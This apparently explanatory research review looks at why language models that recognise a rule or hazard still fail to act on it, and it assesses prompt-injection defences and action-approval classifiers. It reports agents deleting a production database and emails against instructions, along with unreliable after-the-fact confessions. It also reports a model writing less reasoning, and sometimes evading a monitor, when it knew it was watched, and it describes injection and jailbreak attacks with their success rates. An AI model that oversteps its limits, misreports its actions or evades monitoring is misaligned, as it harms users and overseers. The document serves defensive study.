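Other experiments test knowledge and action with separate questions. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), a source reports which options give a reward, and a verified record lets the model check whether the source is honest. Some sources report the opposite of every result. Qwen models that correctly identified such a source as a liar still accepted its reports more than 80% of the time when asked which new option would give a reward. A Llama model acted on its own judgment of the source more often, but less than half the time.

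Because the question about honesty came in a separate prompt, the model may never have considered honesty while choosing. People do something similar when they fall for a scam they would have recognised if asked about it. The result still matters for agents, because testing whether a model can label an email as untrustworthy does not test whether it will use that label when deciding what to do.

The gap looks smaller in more recent models, although the tasks differ too much to establish a trend. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested several of them on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision left it out. Mentioning a treatment is weaker evidence of knowledge than calculating that it is the best one. The gap was widest in the most cautious models,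 which listed the right treatment and then asked for more information or offered several alternatives. An agent with that fault would act too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but only because it committed to a treatment more readily, often the wrong one.

### Does a model know what a classifier can find in it?

A model could also contain information that never appears in its reasoning or its answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) looked for such information in Qwen 2.5 7B. The model had to assess 400 patient messages and case notes and recommend what to do about each one. Doctors had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

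A language model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Each hidden state is a list of numbers, 3,584 in this model, that the next layer works on. Basu and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell hazards from harmless cases. It achieved an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers flagged 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers describe the difference as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

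But the two percentages measure different things. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so it depends only on the ranking. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards flagged, which also depends on the score required to flag a case. A nurse might rank all 400 cases perfectly but have time to phone only the 65 most urgent patients. Her AUROC would be 100% and her sensitivity 45.1%, even though she followed her own ranking when choosing whom to phone.

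Qwen did worse than this nurse because it also raised 40 false alarms. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The classifier was correct in about 96% of cases and Qwen's answers in 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Even that gap is hard to interpret, because the classifier was trained on the doctors' verdicts, whereas the model had only a short instruction. The mixture of cases also made the classifier's job easier. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of those contained a hazard, compared with only 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would be right 80% of the time, with an AUROC of about 83%. The study's classifier did better, but it already reached an AUROC of 96% at the model's first layer, where the model has done very little processing of the text, so much of what it detected may have been the choice of words.

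The researchers also counted some hazards as missed when the model had detected them, because they searched its answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and overlooked advice like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%.

The researchers then tried to correct the answers by changing the model's internal states as it ran. They tested four methods, including one on Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts.

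| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplifying 20 internal features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Pushing states towards those of detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| The same at layer 23, with a stronger push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The method used on Steerling-8B did no better than changing concepts at random. The strongest intervention gave the best result but left 76% of the misses uncorrected. Corrections were also counted using the original phrase search, so a method could be credited with a correction for changing how the model worded its advice.

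The study is good evidence that finding information inside a model is much easier than getting the model to use it. It is weaker evidence of a gap between comprehension and action, because the model's "action" in this test was to report what it found in the text. If comprehension means being able to report, classify or explain, a model that fails to report a hazard has not shown that it understood. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier to flag cases for human review, which would not require the model to act on the information.

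### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Changing one internal signal and observing what else changes can give better evidence of cause and effect. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama and Qwen models trained to refuse harmful requests. Such a model could have one signal for both "this is harmful" and "refuse", or it could assess the request and select its response in separate steps.

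To help distinguish these possibilities, the researchers collected harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the model's hidden states for these requests with its hidden states for requests it had handled correctly. At the last token of the request, the states grouped by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled other harmful requests. A few tokens later, after the markers that close the user's turn, the states grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse, and the same request now resembled the harmless ones that the model accepted.

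To find a direction, the researchers average the model's hidden states over one group of requests and subtract the average over another. The harmfulness direction is the average for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, measured at the end of the request. The refusal direction is the average for refused requests minus the average for accepted ones, measured at the end of the whole prompt. The two directions are nearly unrelated in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The researchers then steer the model by adding a direction to its hidden states while it runs.

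Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as how to make a cake. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers conclude that the refusal direction produces a refusal without changing the model's judgement of whether the request is harmful.

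The cake question alone can't establish this, because "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Anything that pushes the model towards refusing words would preserve that answer, whether or not it changed the model's judgement. The talk slides by Zhao and colleagues include the opposite case, a request for help making a bomb. The model first answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No", which taken literally means that a bomb could do no harm. It seems unlikely that the model had come to believe this. The refusal direction probably acts on the words of refusal more than on any decision to decline, which fits Zhao and colleagues' description of it as a surface-level signal.

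The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because changing it altered both the model's stated judgement and its willingness to help. It therefore seems that a judgement of harm normally leads to refusal, but not always. When the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed.

The chain may be weaker for other kinds of knowledge. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied what four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters do when asked about people or things that don't exist. From the fifth layer on, a classifier could perfectly separate real names from invented ones. But steering along the direction that distinguished them barely changed the models' behaviour, and could even make them fabricate more. Steering along a refusal direction did change their behaviour, although that direction was poor at detecting invented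 names. This gap between detection and control existed before the models were trained to follow instructions. The paper calls it a double dissociation and concludes that detecting and acting are separate faculties. That conclusion goes somewhat further than steering can show, because a signal may affect behaviour through a combination of directions that steering along any single one doesn't reproduce.

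Whether recognising harm leads to refusal also depends heavily on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open models identified something as clearly wrong but still gave substantial help with it. The rate was 4% for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. A model with a general inability to turn judgement into restraint would help with trafficking more often. The difference more likely comes from what developers trained the models to refuse. Employers and governments also use surveillance legally, so a model might classify a system as wrong and still treat the user as entitled to ask for it. Its help would then reflect a judgement about authority rather than an inability to hold back.

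Developers have begun to train models so that recognition leads more reliably to refusal, for example with *HARC* (2026), which couples the two directions.

### Is the gap built into the architecture?

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, thinks language models can know a rule and still break it. (This is not the Zhang who wrote about Parkinson's disease.) When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly and used the same two numbers as an example, this time with the right answer. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome".

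Zhang's explanation has three parts. A model's representation of "9.11" blends all the contexts where those characters appear, including software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. The layers that produce the result can only approximate arithmetic from patterns. Training to predict text also treats explaining a method and applying it as unrelated tasks, so nothing makes the model follow its own explanation. Zhang concludes that such a model cannot apply a method reliably, and expects the problem to persist across model families and sizes.

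Zhang's own example counts against the strongest version of this claim. Claude compared 9.9 with 9.11 correctly in the lesson, so it could make the comparison. It failed when the wording changed, which looks more like a failure to select the right routine than a lack of the routine.

Zhang also tested models without tools or written reasoning. The paper cites a proof that writing out intermediate steps lets this kind of model solve problems it can't solve in a single pass. Zhang regards such steps as a workaround that leaves the underlying defect in place. That may be a fair description of the model alone, but agents normally write out their reasoning and can run code, and we consider a person able to multiply even if they need a pencil to do it.

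Later results support the more modest claim that a model can explain a rule and still fail to apply it, and that how often this happens depends on the task, the training and the model. Schmied and colleagues trained a small model on examples to play about as well as UCB, which suggests that the architecture doesn't fix the size of the gap. On the cancer cases, the gap was below 10% for every model. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model usually pressed another button even with its written reasoning in its context.

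Zhang's examples also show a lack of skill rather than disobedience. Someone who can explain juggling but drops the balls is not failing at self-control. Similarly, an agent that miscalculates a refund needs a calculator, and a gate that could only block the payment would leave the customer without a refund.

### Following many rules at once

Goal neglect is a closer human parallel, and it becomes more common when people's instructions contain more rules. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models for a similar effect. Each model had to write a short text that followed between one and twelve rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs, avoiding a certain word or never repeating a word. Simple programs, rather than a second model, checked every rule.

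On average, the chance of obeying any one rule fell by about 8% with each rule added:

pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1),

where k is the number of rules. With eight rules, the models obeyed each one about 41% of the time, but they obeyed all eight in only 5.7% of texts. Most of this collapse is arithmetic. Even a model that obeyed every rule 90% of the time, with independent failures, would satisfy eight together only 43% of the time. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven rules, and twelve of the fifteen did so at three or fewer. Stronger models have come out since, so the thresholds have probably moved.

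For the comparison with goal neglect, the gradual fall in the pass rate matters more than the collapse, because it shows that a model becomes less likely to obey a rule when it has to obey others too. This supports the idea that a checker with one rule to apply could catch violations by an agent with many rules to follow, but doesn't prove it, since Vasileva tested writing and not checking.

Models followed some rules much better than others under load. They obeyed a ban on a particular word 98% of the time when it was the only rule and 90% of the time across the whole test. A ban on digits also held up fairly well. Compliance fell fastest for rules that required continuous tracking, such as never using a word twice. This is mildly encouraging for agents, because "never email anyone outside the company" is more like a banned word than a running count. But these texts were short, and an agent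 may have to obey such a rule through hundreds of steps.

Vasileva uses partial credit to measure what the paper calls a comprehension–maintenance gap. For example, a 48-word text fails a 50-word target but still scores 0.96. Vasileva takes a high partial score to show that the model understood the rule, which is generous. A model that ignored a ban on repeated words would still earn a good deal of credit, because many words in any short text occur only once. Asking the model to restate each rule afterwards, as Duncan's group did with their volunteers, would have tested understanding better.

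Telling three of the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. Letting models check and revise their work helped some of them a little. The share of texts that satisfied every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

### What a confession shows

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It wiped the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the company's cloud provider. The headline quotes the agent's account of what it had done. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that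 the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the company has since recovered its data.

The model normally receives the whole transcript along with the user's question, so it can read its instructions and its actions and correctly report that they conflict. A different model that had no part in the deletion could write the same confession from the same transcript. We therefore can't tell from the confession what caused the deletion, even though it makes the agent sound like a person who knew the rules and couldn't help breaking them.

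Luria's patient had no transcript to consult, so repeating her instructions correctly showed that she still remembered them, even if her reports of what she had done were unreliable.

An incident two months earlier shows how misleading an agent's account of its actions can be. *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do neither without her approval. The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her inbox was so large that the program had apparently lost her instruction while compressing the conversation to fit the model's limits. When Yue asked whether the agent remembered being told not to act without her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember ...". If the instruction had been lost, the agent could not have been disregarding it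 when it deleted the emails. Yue's question repeated the rule, so the agent could agree that it had broken the rule without remembering the original instruction.

Engineers can get better evidence than by asking the model afterwards if they save the exact text it received just before the forbidden action, give that text to a fresh copy, and ask the copy whether its instructions allow the action. If the copy says no, that would be good evidence of a gap between comprehension and action, while a yes would point to a misunderstanding or a missing rule. Neurologists can't run this test because they can't return a patient to the moment before a mistake. In Yue's case, the copy would probably have said that deleting the emails was allowed.

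## Can the separation be built inside the model?

An agent's program can usually identify the source of each piece of text, because it fetched the email and received the user's request. Getting the model to act on that information is the difficult part. Developers can mark the text, train the model to rank its sources, or change how the model processes text from each source.

### Marking the text

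The simplest method puts a delimiter, such as a row of symbols, before and after each document and tells the model not to obey anything in between. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) tested this on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Delimiters cut the success rate of injections from 32.5% to 11.7% on one test, but only from 24.1% to 22.4% on another. Random markers, which an attacker can't predict, cut the rate to 12.1% on the second test, but raised the success rate of injections from 17.2% to 26.6% on a set of maths problems.

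A delimiter is also text, so an attacker can imitate one. Zverev and colleagues tried an attack in which the document contains a fake answer to the user's request, followed by a fake new instruction in the program's own format. It worked about 97% of the time against a Llama 3.1 model they had trained with markers around its instructions and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says delimiters and role labels are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary".

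### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over anything a tool returns. The model should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are compatible with the higher ones. For example, a car sales bot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but refuse an order to sell a car for a dollar.

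For compatible instructions, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed them at different levels, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. In one example, the developer asked for a Spanish translation of a sentence that said to output only a certain function call. The ordinary model output the function call, while the trained model translated the sentence.

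Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training. The model also more often refused harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. The more serious problem for agents is that the researchers treated all instructions on web pages as ones to ignore, even those in a manual that the user wants the agent to follow.

OpenAI's later version adds a level for developers between the system and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour precisely. Start with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and work down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, then

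Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, unless that would leave nothing, in which case Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

Suppose the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks what a pixel is. The model should define it without using the word, which satisfies both. If the user demands that the model say "pixel", it can't satisfy both, and it should ignore the demand. A sample response in the paper correctly begins with "a picture element" but later breaks the ban by mentioning "pixels per inch".

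During training, a second model writes an attack, tries it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises the attack. A short program then checks whether GPT-5-Mini followed the higher-ranking instruction. Some of the training tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, so GPT-5-Mini can't succeed by refusing anything suspicious. Its average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

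Guo and colleagues also paid people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. The trained model withstood about 99.6% of individual attempts, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task.

Ranking instructions becomes harder with more levels. On the test in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels, but the tests differ in more than the number of levels. Stronger models have appeared since. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow five levels, with larger penalties for violations near the top.

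Training can also make a model ignore some of its user's instructions. SecAlign (latest version 2025) trains a model on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injection. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Heads of Security* that a Llama 3.3 70B model trained this way sometimes mistook its user's later instructions for data. After a question about Thai food, the user asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie. The model replied, "Now, let's get back to cooking", and continued with a recipe for pad thai.

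### Rotating the data

Before a language model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same for instructions and data. Zverev and colleagues' method, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions alone but rotates those of data. It takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

If embeddings had only two numbers and the word "delete" were (1, 0), it would stay (1, 0) in the user's request and become (0, 1) in an email. A word at (3, 1) would become (−1, 3). The rotation turns each embedding by 90 degrees without changing its length. Reversing the rotation recovers the original, so no information is lost and the model should still be able to read the email. The program applies the label, so an attacker who controls only the email's wording cannot change it.

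A model needs further training to use rotated embeddings. The researchers used about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with the instruction and the material to work on labelled separately. None of the tasks contained an attack, so the gains came from the representation, not from practice at resisting injections.

To measure the result, Zverev and colleagues used a separation score. They add an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to a task. For example, the task might be to correct a paragraph's grammar, and the probe might ask for the capital of France. They place the probe once among the instructions and once in the data, and check each response for the answer, here "Paris". Then

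separation score = probes obeyed as instructions but not as data ÷ probes obeyed as instructions.

A model that scores 80% still obeys, when they appear in data, one in five of the probes that it would obey as instructions.

The researchers tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and compared ASIDE with the same models trained using delimiters. ASIDE raised the separation score by between 12.3 percentage points, for Llama 2 7B, and 44.1, for Mistral 7B. Mistral's gain is the largest but the least convincing, because the score counts only probes that a model obeys when they are among its instructions. Mistral obeyed just 25.3% of probes in that position with ASIDE, compared with 45.0% without it. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle test, because Mistral did slightly better on another measure of quality. Qwen3 8B provides stronger evidence for the method. Its separation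 score rose from 45.3% to 71.4%, and it also obeyed more of the probes among its instructions.

ASIDE also made real attacks less successful, though by very different amounts. The figures are averages across the six models.

| Test | Attack success with delimiters | With ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA-text (instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tables) | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA-code (instructions hidden in code) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
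| StruQ (injection after the data) | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ (injection before and after the data) | 45.0% | 36.0% |
| TensorTrust (user tries to gain access without the code) | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf (user tries to extract a password) | 56.1% | 46.7% |
| Purple (user tries to elicit a forbidden word) | 73.1% | 70.3% |
| RuLES (user tries to break simple rules) | 72.1% | 72.1% |

The averages don't show how widely the results varied between models. When the injection came both before and after the data, nearly all the improvement came from Qwen3 and Mistral, and Llama 2 7B became slightly more vulnerable. The researchers trained these models themselves from unfinished versions, so the absolute rates are weak evidence of how commercial products would perform.

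One experiment ties the benefit to the rotation itself. Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and removed the rotation from the embeddings of the probe's tokens only, leaving the text unchanged. The model then obeyed almost twice as many probes.

### Why rotate instead of adding?

An older method, *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024), or ISE, adds a learned list of numbers to each token's embedding, with a different list for each of four levels of authority. If the list for data were (0.2, 0.5), a data token's embedding of (1, 0) would become (1.2, 0.5). In Zverev and colleagues' tests, ISE did not reliably improve separation, and it lowered Qwen3's score from 45.3% to 34.7%, even though this addition seems as good a label as a rotation.

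The label may fade as the model processes the text. With either method, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the first layer. In later layers of Llama 3.1, the classifier did hardly better with ISE than with the ordinary model, while ASIDE kept more of the distinction. But it isn't settled which method works better. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) notes that ISE did better than ASIDE against direct attacks on Qwen3, and Zverev and colleagues' own figures support this on three of the four tests.

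### Larger models and agents with tools

ASIDE's original tests each involved a single request and response. Shilov and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and tested the model on agent tasks that require tools. The model largely lost the ability to call tools. It completed only 10% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under attack, and almost none on three other tests. Three of the researchers who developed ASIDE worked on this study, so a poor implementation is an unlikely explanation. The damage may come from retraining all the model's weights on short exchanges without tools, in which case better training data might prevent it.

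Their own method, Heads of Security, changes much less. As a language model processes each token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers gave every head adjustable gates that can weaken its attention to untrusted text. These gates control what the model draws on but, unlike an action gate, cannot block a tool call.

Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 each to the user's request and an injected command. If the gate multiplies the command's weight by 0.1, it falls to 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two weights are about 0.91 and 0.09. Other heads can attend to the untrusted text normally, so the model can still summarise it. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 46,080 gate settings.

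The gates blocked most attacks from a program trained to write injections. Its best version succeeded 97% of the time against the original GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had already trained to follow an instruction hierarchy. It succeeded 85% of the time with SecAlign and 10% with the gates. Part of this difference may be because the program trained poorly against the gates, since an attacker that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Attackers with full access to the model's internals still succeeded 50% of the time against the gates, but needed about three times as much computation.

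On AgentDojo, the gates cut successful attacks on Llama 3.3 70B from 23.1% to 0.9%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before. On AgentDyn, a more varied test, they cut successful attacks from 18.5% to 1.4%, but task completion without attacks fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

Shilov and colleagues also asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any injected instructions, a task that bears directly on whether comprehension survives. With the gates, the model followed fewer injections (0.37% instead of 0.86%) but also flagged fewer (3.1% instead of 11.0%). A user would be safer from the attack but less likely to hear about it. This trade-off may be avoidable, because when the researchers kept only the gates that increased attention to untrusted text, the model flagged 28.2% of injections and followed 0.32%.

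Zhang, Huang and Gu report attack success rates near zero for a blunter design, which combines source labels with a strong penalty on attention to untrusted text. But their training data make the task easier than it would be in practice, because they labelled only the injected sentence as untrusted and the document around it as permitted. They built one of their test sets the same way. An email program can't identify in advance which sentence is the attack. If it labelled the whole email untrusted, the penalty would also reduce the model's attention to the text it was supposed to summarise.

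### Tying judgement to refusal

*HARC*, a method published in July 2026 by researchers at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, starts from the separate internal signals for recognising harm and refusing. Some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing the refusal signal while leaving the recognition intact. The researchers therefore train the model to activate both signals on harmful requests and neither on harmless ones. For a harmful request, the penalty is

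max(0, m − harm signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal),

where m is the strength that each signal should reach. If m is 0.5 and a jailbreak leaves the harm signal at 0.6 but the refusal signal at 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and training strengthens the refusal. The method applies a similar penalty to the first 32 tokens of the response, because models often recognise harm as they write it even if they missed it in the request. Nothing in the formula makes one signal depend on the other. The link has to develop because training repeatedly raises and lowers them together.

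On Llama 3.1 8B, HARC cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2%. Refusals of harmless requests on one test also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. RepBend, a rival method, lowered jailbreak success slightly further, to 7.8%, but the model then refused 87.8% of those harmless requests.

HARC can only strengthen a judgement that the model already makes. An attack that disguises a harmful request as computer code barely activated the harm signal, and HARC reduced its success rate only from 35.0% to 29.0%. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the other three jailbreaks almost always failed, but this one still worked 24.2% of the time. Anyone able to retrain the model could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples. The researchers didn't test attacks designed with HARC in mind, or agents with tools.

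### Can both approaches be right?

ASIDE weakens the connection between reading an instruction and carrying it out, while HARC strengthens the connection between judging a request harmful and refusing it. The two aims are compatible because they concern different connections. The drive-through worker needs both when a customer orders them to empty the till. The order should have no authority, and recognizing that it would be theft should be enough to make the worker refuse.

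The two methods also address different attacks. HARC would probably do little when a stranger emails an assistant and asks it to forward three messages, because forwarding messages is normally harmless. ASIDE does not help when the legitimate user makes a dangerous request and the program labels it as an instruction.

The two methods could still interfere with each other. A model that pays less attention to untrusted text may miss the evidence it needs to judge an action harmful, as the drop in flagged injections suggests. Coupling judgement to refusal might also give attackers a new way to disrupt legitimate tasks. Someone could put a request for bomb-making instructions in an email, and a model that reacted to it as harmful might refuse to summarise the inbox. None of these studies combined the two methods in one model, so we don't know how serious these problems would be.

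### A label is not a permission

ASIDE, ISE and Heads of Security all need the program to label the text correctly before the model reads it. That is easy when an email arrives through an email tool, but harder when a user pastes a stranger's email into their own message, because the program may label all of it as the user's instructions. Heads of Security normally treats the model's own output as trusted too, so if an agent copies an injected command from an untrusted source into its notes, the copy is treated as trusted.

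Correct labels still don't determine what an agent may do. A user who says "do whatever Maria's email asks" has given the email some authority, but probably not enough to empty a bank account. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't decide which sources to trust or what the user has authorised. In the Bear/Dragon game, the experimenter settles these questions for the child in advance.

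Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in the same way can never guarantee complete protection. Part of their proof concerns how well anything could identify a text's source from the model's internal numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

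½ × (1 − D),

where D measures how far the two sets of numbers differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If D is 0.98, even the best classifier will be wrong 1% of the time.

For the model's inner layers, the proof assumes that the two sets overlap, which is much of what ASIDE is designed to prevent. But removing the overlap would not be enough. In the Llama 3.1 model with ASIDE, a classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data at the first layer, so the information about the source was available. Yet of the probes the model would have obeyed as instructions, it still obeyed about 17% when they appeared in its data.

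Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation by construction, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, attention masks that completely block certain connections, and an external component that authorises tool calls. Of these three, only the external component can refuse a tool call after the model has made it. Training, rotated embeddings and attention gates all make a bad tool call less likely, but they cannot stop the program from running one that the model still produces.

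## Can a second model approve or block an agent's actions?

The external component that authorises tool calls can itself be a language model. A second model can compare a loose request, such as "clean up my old branches", with the command an agent proposes, which is hard to do with a fixed rule. Companies already run second models alongside their agents, but only some of these models can stop an action.

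Guard models screen text. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks each user's prompt before the main model begins to answer. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses according to *TRACE* (2026), can also check the answer. A guard model only produces a label, such as "unsafe", and the program around it determines whether that label blocks anything.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) gave the guard model Qwen3Guard a user's request and the command a coding agent proposed, and blocked any command the model labelled unsafe or controversial. Judging commands is difficult for guard models because they mostly learn to recognise harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon. Whether deleting a file is harmful can depend on who owns it, but the command looks the same either way.

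Monitors watch an agent as it works, often by reading its reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that covers all of the model's tool use and reads its written reasoning, tool calls and tool results. When the model is working inside OpenAI, the monitor pages people, who can stop the work. The monitor only sends alerts, so a fast action may finish before anyone responds.

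OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more than watching its actions alone. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did. When testers told the model that a monitor would read its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, and it occasionally evaded a monitor that read only the reasoning. OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be obvious without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work on a safety test would be harder to catch, because it looks like an honest failure when judged by actions alone.

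The closest thing to an action gate is a classifier that checks each tool call before it runs and can block it. Codex has one called Auto-review, which checks certain commands that would run outside its sandbox. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its auto mode, and Anthropic has published enough about it to show where such a gate works and fails.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code used to ask users before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to approve such actions.

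Many actions never reach that model. Claude Code runs tools on an allow-list without review because they can't change anything, such as those that read and search files. Users can add their own rules to the list, but auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as one that permits every Python command. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because checking each one would slow down routine work and programmers normally use version control, which lets them review and undo changes.

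Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. Its first stage gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If this stage allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, a second stage receives the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

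The classifier checks actions against a list of more than twenty kinds to block, such as mass deletion, sending private data outside the company and switching off security logs. It then takes into account some standard exceptions and what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

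### What the classifier doesn't read

In the original design, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose and everything the tools returned.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's prose because the prose might persuade it to make a bad decision. An agent about to delete something could write that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and the classifier might accept this without checking. The classifier doesn't see tool results either, because injected commands arrive through them. If a command on a web page leads an agent to try to send a file of passwords to a stranger, the classifier can tell from the tool call and the user's messages that the user didn't ask for this. Leaving out tool results also addresses Schneier's worry that a screening model needs its own protection from injection, at least for text that arrives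 through tools.

When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a shorter transcript is easier to judge. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it did not receive the messages containing those requests.

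The main loss is information about where the agent got its targets. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up a list of jobs and proposes to cancel number 4812. The list shows each job's owner, but the classifier doesn't see tool results, so it gets only the number. It can't determine whose job this is, or even whether the agent made up the number. Anthropic accepted this loss in return for protection against injection.

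The classifier also can't catch an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad plan. A monitor that reads the reasoning could, and Anthropic regards the two as complementary.

Since March, Anthropic has restored some of the context given to the classifier. According to the company's current documentation, the classifier also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier, which therefore doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

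Two other checks in auto mode can only warn. One scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a caution if they look like an attempted injection. In the other, the classifier reviews work that the agent delegated to a second agent. If it finds a problem in the finished work, it attaches a warning to the report but still delivers it. The classifier can, however, block the delegation at the start. This matters because the second agent receives the first agent's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so an unauthorised task would look authorised from then on.

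### What the error rates mean

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

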